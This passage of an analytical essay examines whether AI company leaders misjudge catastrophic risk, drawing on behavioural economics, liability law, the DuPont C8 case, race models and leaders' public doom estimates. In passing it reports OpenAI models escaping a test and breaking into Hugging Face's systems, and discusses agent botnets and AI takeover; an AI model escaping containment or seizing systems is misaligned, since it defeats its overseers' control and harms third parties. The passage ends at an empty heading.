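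People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to start AI companies, and investors probably prefer founders who promise fast growth. Researchers who become more worried may leave, and less worried people may replace them. Over time, this selection could make the industry's leaders more optimistic as a group, even if no individual becomes more optimistic.

Selection could also favor leaders who worry about catastrophe. Some people start AI companies because they are worried about the technology and want careful developers to lead. These founders may take the danger more seriously than most people, although they still have to believe their involvement makes things better. Customers and employees may also prefer a company that seems safe.

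### Disaster myopia

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) describe how a whole industry can come to ignore a danger it once took seriously. Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the probability of a rare shock more and more as time passes without one. They used it to explain why banks lent so much to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982.

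People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember an example. As bankers' memories of the last crisis fade, they lower their estimate of the risk of another. Once the estimate falls below some threshold, they treat it as zero. Competition makes this worse, because a bank that still charges borrowers for the risk loses business to banks that don't. When a crisis comes, bankers overestimate the risk and may refuse even good loans.

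Similarly, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade, according to Sunstein.

A few years without an accident are weak evidence that the risk is low, so a careful person would usually lower her estimate of it only slightly. A leader who becomes much more relaxed after a few safe releases has given them too much weight, unless she has other evidence, such as better safety tests.

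Banks had seen debt crises before 1982, but as bankers' memories of them faded, the risk came to seem unreal. Nobody has yet seen a misaligned AI system cause a catastrophe, so that risk could seem unreal to AI leaders from the start. However, they have heard about the danger for years, which bankers before 1982 probably had not.

### When managers overreact

Some evidence suggests that managers give vivid dangers too much weight. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?*, studied American companies that were near areas struck by hurricanes but hadn't been hit themselves. Their managers set aside more cash than managers of companies farther away and wrote more about hurricane risk in their reports to investors, although a strike nearby doesn't make another hurricane more likely.

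Dessaint and Matray found that, over time, managers mentioned hurricanes less and the companies' cash returned to normal. They also concluded that holding the extra cash was a mistake that cost shareholders money.

Dessaint and Matray also tested whether the managers were responding to real damage in the region, such as lost customers. They looked at violent earthquakes outside the United States, which could hardly damage an American company's local economy. Companies in earthquake-prone parts of the United States still increased their cash after these earthquakes.

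The study is strong evidence because it examines real decisions with real money, and it contradicts the claim that managers always ignore rare disasters. But the managers overreacted only after a disaster had happened nearby or attracted a lot of attention, so the study doesn't show that managers prepare too much for a disaster nobody has seen.

Vivid stories might make people worry about a catastrophe even if nothing like it has happened. Some critics say this has already happened with AI. A June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, for example, argued that talk of an AI doomsday was distracting people from harms AI was already causing. If these critics are right, leaders may spend too much on preventing a remote catastrophe and too little on problems such as fraud and discrimination.

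Psychological research gives this argument some support. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more worried, even when the discussion was mostly assurances that the danger was tiny. He also cites a study in which people who heard conflicting accounts of a risk gave more weight to the alarming one. AI researchers have discussed extinction for years, so their fear could have grown without any new evidence.

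But a frightening story can still be true, and people may have good reasons to worry. Sunstein himself allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can say how likely it is, as may well be the case with AI. The critics would also need to show that the leaders' fear affects their decisions, because a leader who talks about extinction in interviews but still releases her models on schedule hasn't given it too much weight.

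### Before and after a first serious incident

These patterns lead to different predictions about how leaders will behave before and after a first serious accident.

| Pattern | Before a first serious incident | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | Leaders make almost no allowance for a catastrophe, whatever the estimates in their reports | They suddenly start to take the risk seriously |
| Disaster myopia | Leaders become less careful with each safe release | They stop even fairly safe projects, then slowly return to their old habits |
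| Overweighting vivid dangers | Leaders delay models even when the risk is very small | They delay even more, including at companies where the risk hasn't changed |
| Accurate judgment | Leaders change their plans only when they get new evidence | They become more careful if the incident reveals something new, and stay that way |

A sudden increase in caution after an incident is therefore weak evidence about how leaders had judged the risk, because we would expect it under all four patterns. AI developers paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, but leaders who had judged the risk well might have done the same if they learned something from the incidents.

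How much caution increases, and how long it lasts, are better evidence. The observer in the earlier example thought a release was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 0.1% risk, so her average estimate was 0.55%. After an accident, it should rise to about 0.92%, less than double, and stay near there until she learns more. If leaders instead stopped all their projects and then went back to normal within two years without new evidence, they would be acting like the managers in the hurricane study.

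March and Shapira found that managers ignore unlikely events in general, while Dessaint and Matray found that they overreact to a particular event they have just seen. These findings are consistent, since the same person can do both. Before a first AI catastrophe, neglect is therefore a bigger worry than overreaction, though years of warnings could make AI leaders an exception.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

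It isn't clear how well the laboratory results apply to a company's board. The students in the button experiment could lose only 64 cents on the worst outcome, and the electric shocks were imaginary. Directors of an AI company may be making decisions that affect billions of dollars and many lives. They also have more time, expert staff and colleagues who can challenge them.

Larger stakes and business experience don't seem to remove these biases. In a study cited by Tversky and Kahneman, experienced oil executives showed the same general pattern as the students when they considered large but hypothetical gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman also gave a choice problem to 156 money managers, and about half broke a basic rule of consistent decision-making.

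Trout reports that research finds the same kinds of bias in company managers, although he thinks the subject is understudied. Older companies tend to manage catastrophic risks better if their industry has already had a disaster. He also finds no evidence in the research that companies generally overinsure against small, common losses, as some consumers do. These findings give some support to the view that companies, at least in new industries, are more likely to neglect the risk of a catastrophe than to exaggerate it.

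The biggest difference is that people in most of these experiments could read the odds or learn them by trying a gamble many times, while a board has to rely on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Directors who approve a release because of a poor estimate may still have given that estimate the right weight.

Boards could make this easier to judge by recording the level of risk at which they would have delayed a release. A director who would wait at 2% but not at 0.1% is paying attention to the probability, even if her estimate proves wrong. If she would release the model at any figure her staff might plausibly give, their estimate has no effect on her decision.

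## The view that leaders judge the risk correctly but others bear the loss

Suppose the directors in the worked example will keep their shares for the full ten years, know that releasing the model now adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, and give that 1% its full weight. They still release the model, because the company gains $30 billion and its own expected loss is only $10 billion. The other $100 billion of expected loss falls on everyone else.

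On this view, leaders neglect catastrophes because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. A leader who judges the risk without bias, plans for the long term and gives some weight to the harm to strangers could still release a risky model.

The gap is even larger if a catastrophe could kill a large part of the population. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from US policymakers' value of roughly $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. The hypothetical company's expected loss from the same 1% risk is still $10 billion.

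Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. These judgments help identify who might be harmed, but they aren't evidence of how leaders make decisions.

### Why damages don't close the gap

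Courts can turn an externality into a company's own cost by making the company pay for the harm. If the hypothetical company expected to pay for all the harm, its expected loss would equal society's, $110 billion, and it would wait.

Limited liability is one reason shareholders may not bear the full loss when their company causes harm. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims usually can't claim the shareholders' homes or savings. Victims can collect only from the company, which may not have enough money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award.

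Suppose an accident would leave the company's business intact but make it liable for the harm. A company worth $1,000 billion would pay up to $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of owing $100 billion, and up to $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of owing $1,000 billion. It would pay no more than $10 billion even if the damages were larger, because it can't lose more than it is worth. In the worked example, the threat of damages adds nothing to the company's incentive to prevent the accident, because the accident destroys the company and leaves the victims nothing to collect.

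However, the possibility of bankruptcy also gives owners some reason to spend on safety, because they would lose that money to victims anyway if an accident bankrupted the company. Trout notes, following the economist Steven Shavell, that this effect is small when accidents are rare. At a 1% risk, each dollar of safety spending effectively costs the owners 99 cents.

Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause.

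Leaders may also expect the government to rescue them. If the hypothetical company's owners thought a rescue had a 50% chance of saving their whole investment, their expected loss would fall to $5 billion and their break-even probability would double to 6%. Friedman (2025) suggests in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that letting an AI developer collapse could interrupt important safety work or send its staff and technology to a less careful rival, which might give a government reason to rescue it. But a rescue can save a company and still leave its shareholders with nothing, and a government might prefer to shut down a company whose AI had just caused a catastrophe.

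### DuPont and C8

The large American chemical company DuPont shows how this can happen. From 1951 to 2013, it released a chemical called C8, or PFOA, from a West Virginia plant that made the nonstick coating Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents, disclosed in lawsuits, to work out what DuPont's managers knew and what they stood to gain or lose.

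By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down naturally and builds up in the body. In 1981, its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of rats that had ingested C8. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

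In 1984, DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from around the plant, and tests found C8 in it. In May, senior managers met to decide whether to give up C8, install equipment to burn it before it escaped, or carry on as before. They carried on, and the company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what the choices were worth in 1984, reducing later sums to reflect the interest DuPont could have earned in the meantime.

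| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from continuing to use C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people living closest to the plant, and it leaves out damage to the environment. Even so, the incinerator would have been worth its cost to society if it had prevented just 6% of that harm.

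DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties, before adjusting for inflation, but it paid them very late. The largest was a $670 million settlement in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984, that settlement was worth only about $31 million at the time of the decision.

In the paper's model, a company that cares only about its shareholders will skip a precaution if:

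B > π(L + R)

B is what the company saves by skipping the precaution, π is the chance of getting caught, L is the legal penalty if it is caught, and R is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation. If R is zero, DuPont's managers should have skipped the incinerator as long as they thought the chance of getting caught was below 18.8 / 100, or about 19%.

Nobody knows what chance they had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think it was lower than 19%. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept quiet. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. This suggests that companies had often hidden risks without getting caught.

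They also point to four pieces of bad luck for DuPont. The victims found a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. He obtained unusually frank emails from DuPont's own lawyer. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The victims' lawyers used settlement money to pay for a large health study, which linked C8 to disease. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

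That argument is weaker than it looks, and the 11,000 reports are better evidence. DuPont could have been caught in other ways, such as through a leak or another lawsuit, so its overall chance of getting caught was higher than its chance of getting caught in exactly this way.

Regulation and reputation didn't stop DuPont either. A 1976 law let companies keep using existing chemicals without testing them unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont was withholding much of that evidence. By the time the story became public, the managers involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

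Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting may well have been the best decision for DuPont's shareholders. DuPont could pay the penalties, so it wasn't judgment-proof. But it avoided most of the cost because its victims didn't know what was happening to them and the penalties came decades later. Even a patient investor would have discounted them to a small fraction of their size.

### What the records would show if managers had been biased

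Managers who sincerely believed C8 was harmless would also have skipped the incinerator, so the decision alone doesn't tell us which view is right.

A memo about the 1984 meeting supports the view that the managers misjudged the risk. It reported "a consensus" that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 wasn't a health hazard, but it left out important findings, so some of the managers may not have known about them. Shapira and Zingales accept that the size of the danger was uncertain and that the documents don't clearly show senior managers deciding to harm people.

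But the same managers were assured that their workers' exposure was within the company's limits, while the memo mentioned no limit for the neighbors. The workers probably took in more C8, so it made sense to worry about them first. It is harder to explain why nobody seems to have asked what level was safe for people drinking the water. DuPont later set a limit of 1 part per billion for the community. After finding higher levels in the area, it raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

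In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure to the chemical C8, but executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". Managers who were confident that C8 was safe should have welcomed a study, since it would have helped them in court, but those who feared the answer had a good reason not to look, because they would have to pay only if someone proved the harm. A company lawyer taught staff how to avoid leaving written evidence about C8.

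An honest mistake explains these records less well than the view that managers judged the risk correctly but others bore the loss. However, most of the secrecy came after 1984, so it is weaker evidence of what managers believed at the meeting. Both explanations can also apply at once, because people may find it easier to avoid learning about a danger when someone else will suffer from it.

Short horizons are harder to rule out. DuPont's executives held about 1.5 million stock options, and the company based bonuses on its earnings, so they may have cared mostly about the next few years. But if the incinerator was a bad investment for shareholders even over 30 years, patient managers would have rejected it too. To separate the two views, an investigator would need a case in which managers refused prevention that would clearly have paid off for shareholders in the long run.

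DuPont's experience is also an imperfect guide to AI. C8 did its damage slowly and out of sight, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably be obvious and bring lawsuits quickly. If so, an AI company couldn't rely on secrecy and delay as DuPont did, and its ability to pay would matter much more.

### Are AI companies judgment-proof?

Friedman, a law student when he wrote his article, argues that no AI company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. He compares the possible damage with that of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Because a company can't pay more than it has, he says, it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, and their victims won't be fully compensated.

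Trout had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but he changed his mind when he looked at the companies' finances. He asked whether a developer could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company easily could. Some smaller companies probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to if investors had given them more money.

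Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. By Trout's test, the problem has since become smaller, because $20 billion is less than 2% of Anthropic's later value of about $1.3 trillion.

But Trout and Friedman are mostly answering different questions. Trout chose $20 billion because he wanted to know what insurance could fix, while Friedman is worried about much larger losses. The pandemic's $16 trillion cost is about 12 times Anthropic's value. A company's market value also overstates what it could pay, because after a catastrophe its share price would probably collapse and its best researchers could leave. So Anthropic can pass Trout's test and still be unable to pay for the accidents that worry Friedman.

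Trout also thinks the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. He concludes that something other than judgment-proofness must be driving them. This doesn't follow for the largest catastrophes, because we would expect the same behavior if Friedman were right. In the worked example, putting another $80 billion at risk would raise the company's expected loss from $10 billion to only $10.8 billion, and it would still release.

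Trout puts more blame on competition and on leaders' biases. Competition encourages companies to prevent the accidents their customers notice. For example, a company will win business by fixing a chatbot that often invents facts. But customers can't easily tell which company has reduced the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, so reducing it wins few sales. A start-up that is losing money may also worry more about falling behind its rivals than about a rare disaster.

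Friedman also blames competition, so the disagreement with Trout is about which problem matters most. Trout's argument is stronger for an accident costing $20 billion. Friedman is surely right that no developer could pay for one costing trillions, but this doesn't show that fear of a larger bill would change what leaders do.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Competition can lead companies to risk a catastrophe even if they would suffer from it themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, but it slows the company down and makes it less likely to win the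 large reward for finishing first.

If the industry's total resources are fixed and more companies split them, each company devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher.

Companies in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect to lose from achieving it but race anyway. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda said that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so the company "may as well participate" and hope to win.

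A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company gains 100 if it wins safely and loses 300 if any company causes a catastrophe, and whichever company wins has a 30% chance of causing one.

- If nobody builds AGI, the company gets 0.
- If it wins, it gets 70% of 100 minus 30% of 300, which is −20.
- If a rival wins, it gets −90.

The company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the company is 70 better off winning. Making the catastrophe twice as bad doesn't change this, because the result becomes −110 if the company wins and −180 if a rival does. The severity of the catastrophe matters only if the company can make it less likely, for example by building AGI more carefully than its rival would.

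This could also explain why some leaders warn about catastrophe while building AI as fast as they can. They may believe what they say and give the risk its full weight, but think that stopping alone would achieve little. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying that he had held back on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not". A leader who wants to keep building could also use this argument as an excuse, so the quotation alone doesn't show that the model is right.

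In the model, if a company can convincingly promise to move more slowly, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Companies may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest, because it would relieve the pressure to cut corners. Giving each company more resources also always brings AGI sooner in the model, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are few companies and raises it when there are many.

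The main result depends on the pool of resources being fixed. In reality, a new AI company can attract money that would otherwise have gone to another industry, so it may not leave its rivals with less to spend on safety. Some safety work also makes products better, which weakens the trade-off with speed. Nobody has measured what companies would gain or lose from AGI well enough to say whether the industry is above or below the critical number. The model shows that well-informed companies could race toward a disaster, but not that they are doing so.

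Governments may face the same problem. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that investment theory usually predicts people will wait when a decision is very uncertain. Yet he observes that the United States and China are speeding up, even as they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this with a model of a race in which each country fears the other will win.

### When customers pay for safety

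Some of the benefits of safety work go to other people even in ordinary business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

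Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants to take customers from the others. But the developer may spend too little. Suppose $1 million of safety work would save the agencies $1.5 million, but the developer can bargain for only half of the savings. It would spend $1 million to receive $750,000, so it wouldn't do the work.

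Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophes out of the model, which covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that the developer's reputation doesn't suffer, which seems unrealistic for a company as well known as OpenAI. Still, the model suggests that a developer can spend too little on safety even when the people who benefit from it are paying customers. Most victims of a catastrophe wouldn't be customers, so the developer couldn't charge them for preventing it.

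### What would change these leaders' decisions

If this view is right, leaders should be noticeably more careful about accidents that hurt their own company or its customers than about equally likely accidents that hurt strangers. A leader who treats small probabilities as zero would neglect both kinds, as would one who plans to sell her shares before either could happen. DuPont's concern for its workers but not its neighbors fits the pattern this view predicts.

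The board in the worked example already knows the risk, so better forecasts would help only if they showed that the risk was above the company's break-even point. Longer vesting wouldn't help, because the directors already plan to keep their shares for ten years.

At a 1% risk, the board would wait only if the company stood to lose at least $3,000 billion, three times what it is worth. The threat of damages can't make a single company face a loss that large, which is why Friedman wants other developers to share the cost of damages and Trout wants compulsory insurance, with premiums that a company has to pay before anything goes wrong.

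## The view that AI leaders have enough at stake to be careful

A large enough AI catastrophe would also hurt the people who caused it. A founder with most of her money in her company's shares would lose that money if an accident destroyed the company, and in the worst accidents she and her family would die along with everyone else. On this view, leaders don't need courts, regulators or better-designed pay contracts to make them careful, because they already want to protect themselves.

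### The case for self-interest

Founders usually have far more of their money in one company than a sensible investor would. A pension fund can lose its whole stake in an AI company and still pay its pensioners, but a founder could lose nearly everything she owns. This gives her a reason to be more cautious than her shareholders would like.

Customers also pay for reliable systems. A bank won't buy an AI system that might delete its records, so a company whose models are easier to control should win business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has tried to make safety something AI companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top".

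One company's accident could also bring down the whole industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing the technology down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). US officials had also made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model because its abilities resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. Governments would probably restrict AI much more after a deadly accident, which would hurt even the careful companies.

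The argument about customers is the weakest of these. Trout points out that customers notice everyday failures much more easily than a small change in the risk of catastrophe. Caution can also lose a company customers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The dispute was about misuse, not misalignment, but it shows that a very large customer may punish restraint.

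### What a founder stands to lose

A founder who owns 2% of the hypothetical $1,000 billion company has shares worth $20 billion. Releasing the model now adds 3% to their value, so she gains $0.6 billion. A 1% chance that the shares become worthless costs her $0.2 billion on average. If she counts only money, she releases the model, just as the company would.

If the accident would also kill her, she has to count her life as well. Suppose each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the one before. She then waits only if she values her life at more than $40 billion, twice her fortune. At that value, the 1% chance of dying adds an expected loss of $0.4 billion, which cancels out her gain.

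Hardly anyone values money like this, though. A person with $20 billion would barely notice another $0.6 billion. Economists often assume logarithmic utility instead, where "utility" means how good an outcome is for someone and equal percentage changes in wealth always matter equally. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then worth as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. On this assumption, she waits if:

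p × D > (1 − p) × ln(1.03)

Here p is the added risk of a fatal accident, D is how much worse it is for her to die than to live with her present fortune, and ln(1.03) is what a 3% gain in wealth is worth to her. At a 1% risk, she waits if D is more than about 2.9. That is roughly the loss from a twentyfold fall in wealth, so she waits if she would rather live with $1 billion than die with $20 billion.

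Almost everyone would. If she would give up all but $1 million to stay alive, D is about 9.9, and she waits at any risk above 0.3%. She could sell her shares after a two-year vesting schedule, but that wouldn't reduce her own exposure to a fatal accident.

The risk of an accident could make a founder wait even if she would survive it. With logarithmic utility and $100 million outside the company, she waits if the risk is above 0.55%. With $5 billion outside it, she waits only if the risk is above about 1.5%, because she would still be very rich after the company collapsed. A founder who has already sold a lot of shares therefore has less to fear from such an accident.

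### Accidents that self-interest doesn't cover

The table compares the founder's break-even probability with society's for different accidents.

| Accident | Founder's break-even | Society's break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the company and does $10,000 billion of harm to others; she survives and values money linearly | 3% | 0.27% |
| The same, with logarithmic utility and $100 million in other savings | 0.55% | 0.27% |
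| Does $500 billion of damage, of which the company pays $50 billion; she values money linearly | 60% | 6% |
| Kills her and all 340 million Americans; she would give up all but $1 million to live | 0.3% | About 0.0009% |

The $500 billion accident is similar in size to one that Amodei has warned about. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. AI leaders would probably survive this, so fear for their own lives gives them little reason to prevent it. Their companies might survive too.

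At the other extreme, the founder has a very strong reason to avoid an accident that kills everyone, but not nearly strong enough to make her as careful as society needs. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of all Americans would cost $3,400 trillion, and society should wait unless the added risk is below about 1 in 110,000. The founder would accept a risk more than 300 times higher because she counts only her own life rather than all 340 million. If she cared about three relatives as much as herself, she would still accept a risk of up to about 0.07%.

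Investors have even less reason to worry about extinction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the company's shares with its bonds and notes that the two perform identically if AI kills everyone. So an investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility.

### What leaders say about the probability

A founder's stake in her own survival makes her careful only if she thinks a fatal accident could really happen, and several AI leaders say it could.

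Amodei, who has long put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, said on September 17, 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk, of xAI, gave a figure of 10% to 20% in October 2024, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (2024).

Altman avoids estimating the chance that AI causes extinction. In September 2026, he said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies must act so that they don't take that risk, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this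 year*).

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could.

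Leaders at Google have usually been vaguer. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said the risk of extinction was "not zero" but that any figure was "just guessing", according to *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026). In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

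Other technology leaders dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01% while he worked at Meta, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. LeCun, now the founder of AMI Labs, says any figure is a wild guess but that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea "overhyped" in 2018.

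These figures are hard to compare because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control that people survive. They also cover AI in general, not just today's models. According to *‘AI could kill all humans’* in Financial Express, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but he says the risk from today's models is low.

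Still, a 10% total risk is hard to reconcile with treating every release as safe. If 100 releases contributed equally to that risk, each would add about 0.1%. That is below the 0.27% break-even in the original example, but more than 100 times society's break-even for an accident that kills all Americans. A leader who believes the 10% and counts everyone's life can approve a release only if she thinks that model adds almost none of the danger, or that waiting wouldn't reduce it. Someone who agrees with LeCun wouldn't have this problem, since a total risk of 0.01% spread over 100 releases is 0.0001% each.

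So the leaders who give double-digit figures don't seem to be rounding down, at least when they talk.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Their statements are good evidence only if they are sincere. Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to bring in regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and some people called it "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

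Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a related accusation. In Fortune (2025), Amodei described it as the claim that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely, and he called this an "outrageous lie".

If talk of extinction were good advertising, we would expect more technology companies to use it. But Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have all grown enormously while their leaders played down the danger. This reply isn't decisive, because warnings may help a company known for its caution more than one that sells chips.

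Current and former employees also describe private fear within the companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. Coxon had less reason to promote the company after leaving, so his account is fairly strong evidence that the fear is real.

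The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's S-1 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Although companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, a warning can protect them if investors later sue. Companies also commonly list a sprawling set of risks when they go public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so Anthropic had little reason to leave this one out.

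The tone of Anthropic's S-1 is better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If fear attracted investors, Anthropic would surely have stressed the danger more in a document written for them.

Altman's record is harder to interpret. In 2015, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in November 2023, when OpenAI was far larger, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have used fear to raise money and stopped when he no longer needed to, softened a sincere belief to reassure investors and politicians, or changed his mind.

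The warnings probably do help Anthropic's reputation, but people can benefit from saying what they believe. If the critics are right that leaders privately think the risk is tiny, leaders' high public estimates are not evidence of how they make decisions, and they could still be treating the risk as zero.

### "Others would build it anyway"

If leaders do believe the risk is high, their usual reason for carrying on is the one Musk gave, that stopping alone wouldn't help. According to Downes, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

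Expecting a rival to release a dangerous model anyway can outweigh even a strong fear of death. The founder who would give up all but $1 million to live would wait if releasing her model carried a 1% risk of killing her. But if she thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model while she waits, waiting reduces her risk by only 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 0.9%. She needs a reduction of about 0.3 points to make up for the money she would lose by waiting, so she releases the model, even though she values her life as much as before.

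Many leaders add that their company would be more careful than whoever replaced it. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. According to The News International, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy replies that uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is equally bad whoever creates it. If he is right, a leader can't claim to make the world safer by building superintelligence first, though she might still decide to make money while she can.

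Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument reasonably defends running an AI company, but it does little to justify releasing a model six months early, because that would skip safety work, which is the kind of care he says matters.

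A leader who would slow down if her rivals did should want an agreement that binds all of them. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complained that people who justify the race by pointing to China don't even raise the idea of a treaty. That complaint has become weaker. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies and then governments coordinate to slow AI down, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported him.

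But President Trump and China have both rejected a slowdown, and a leader risks little by supporting an agreement that governments are refusing to make. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company won't slow down on its own. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Many of the employees who asked for government help were especially worried about this, so the company has a business interest in pursuing something its own staff fear.

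### "The benefits are vast"

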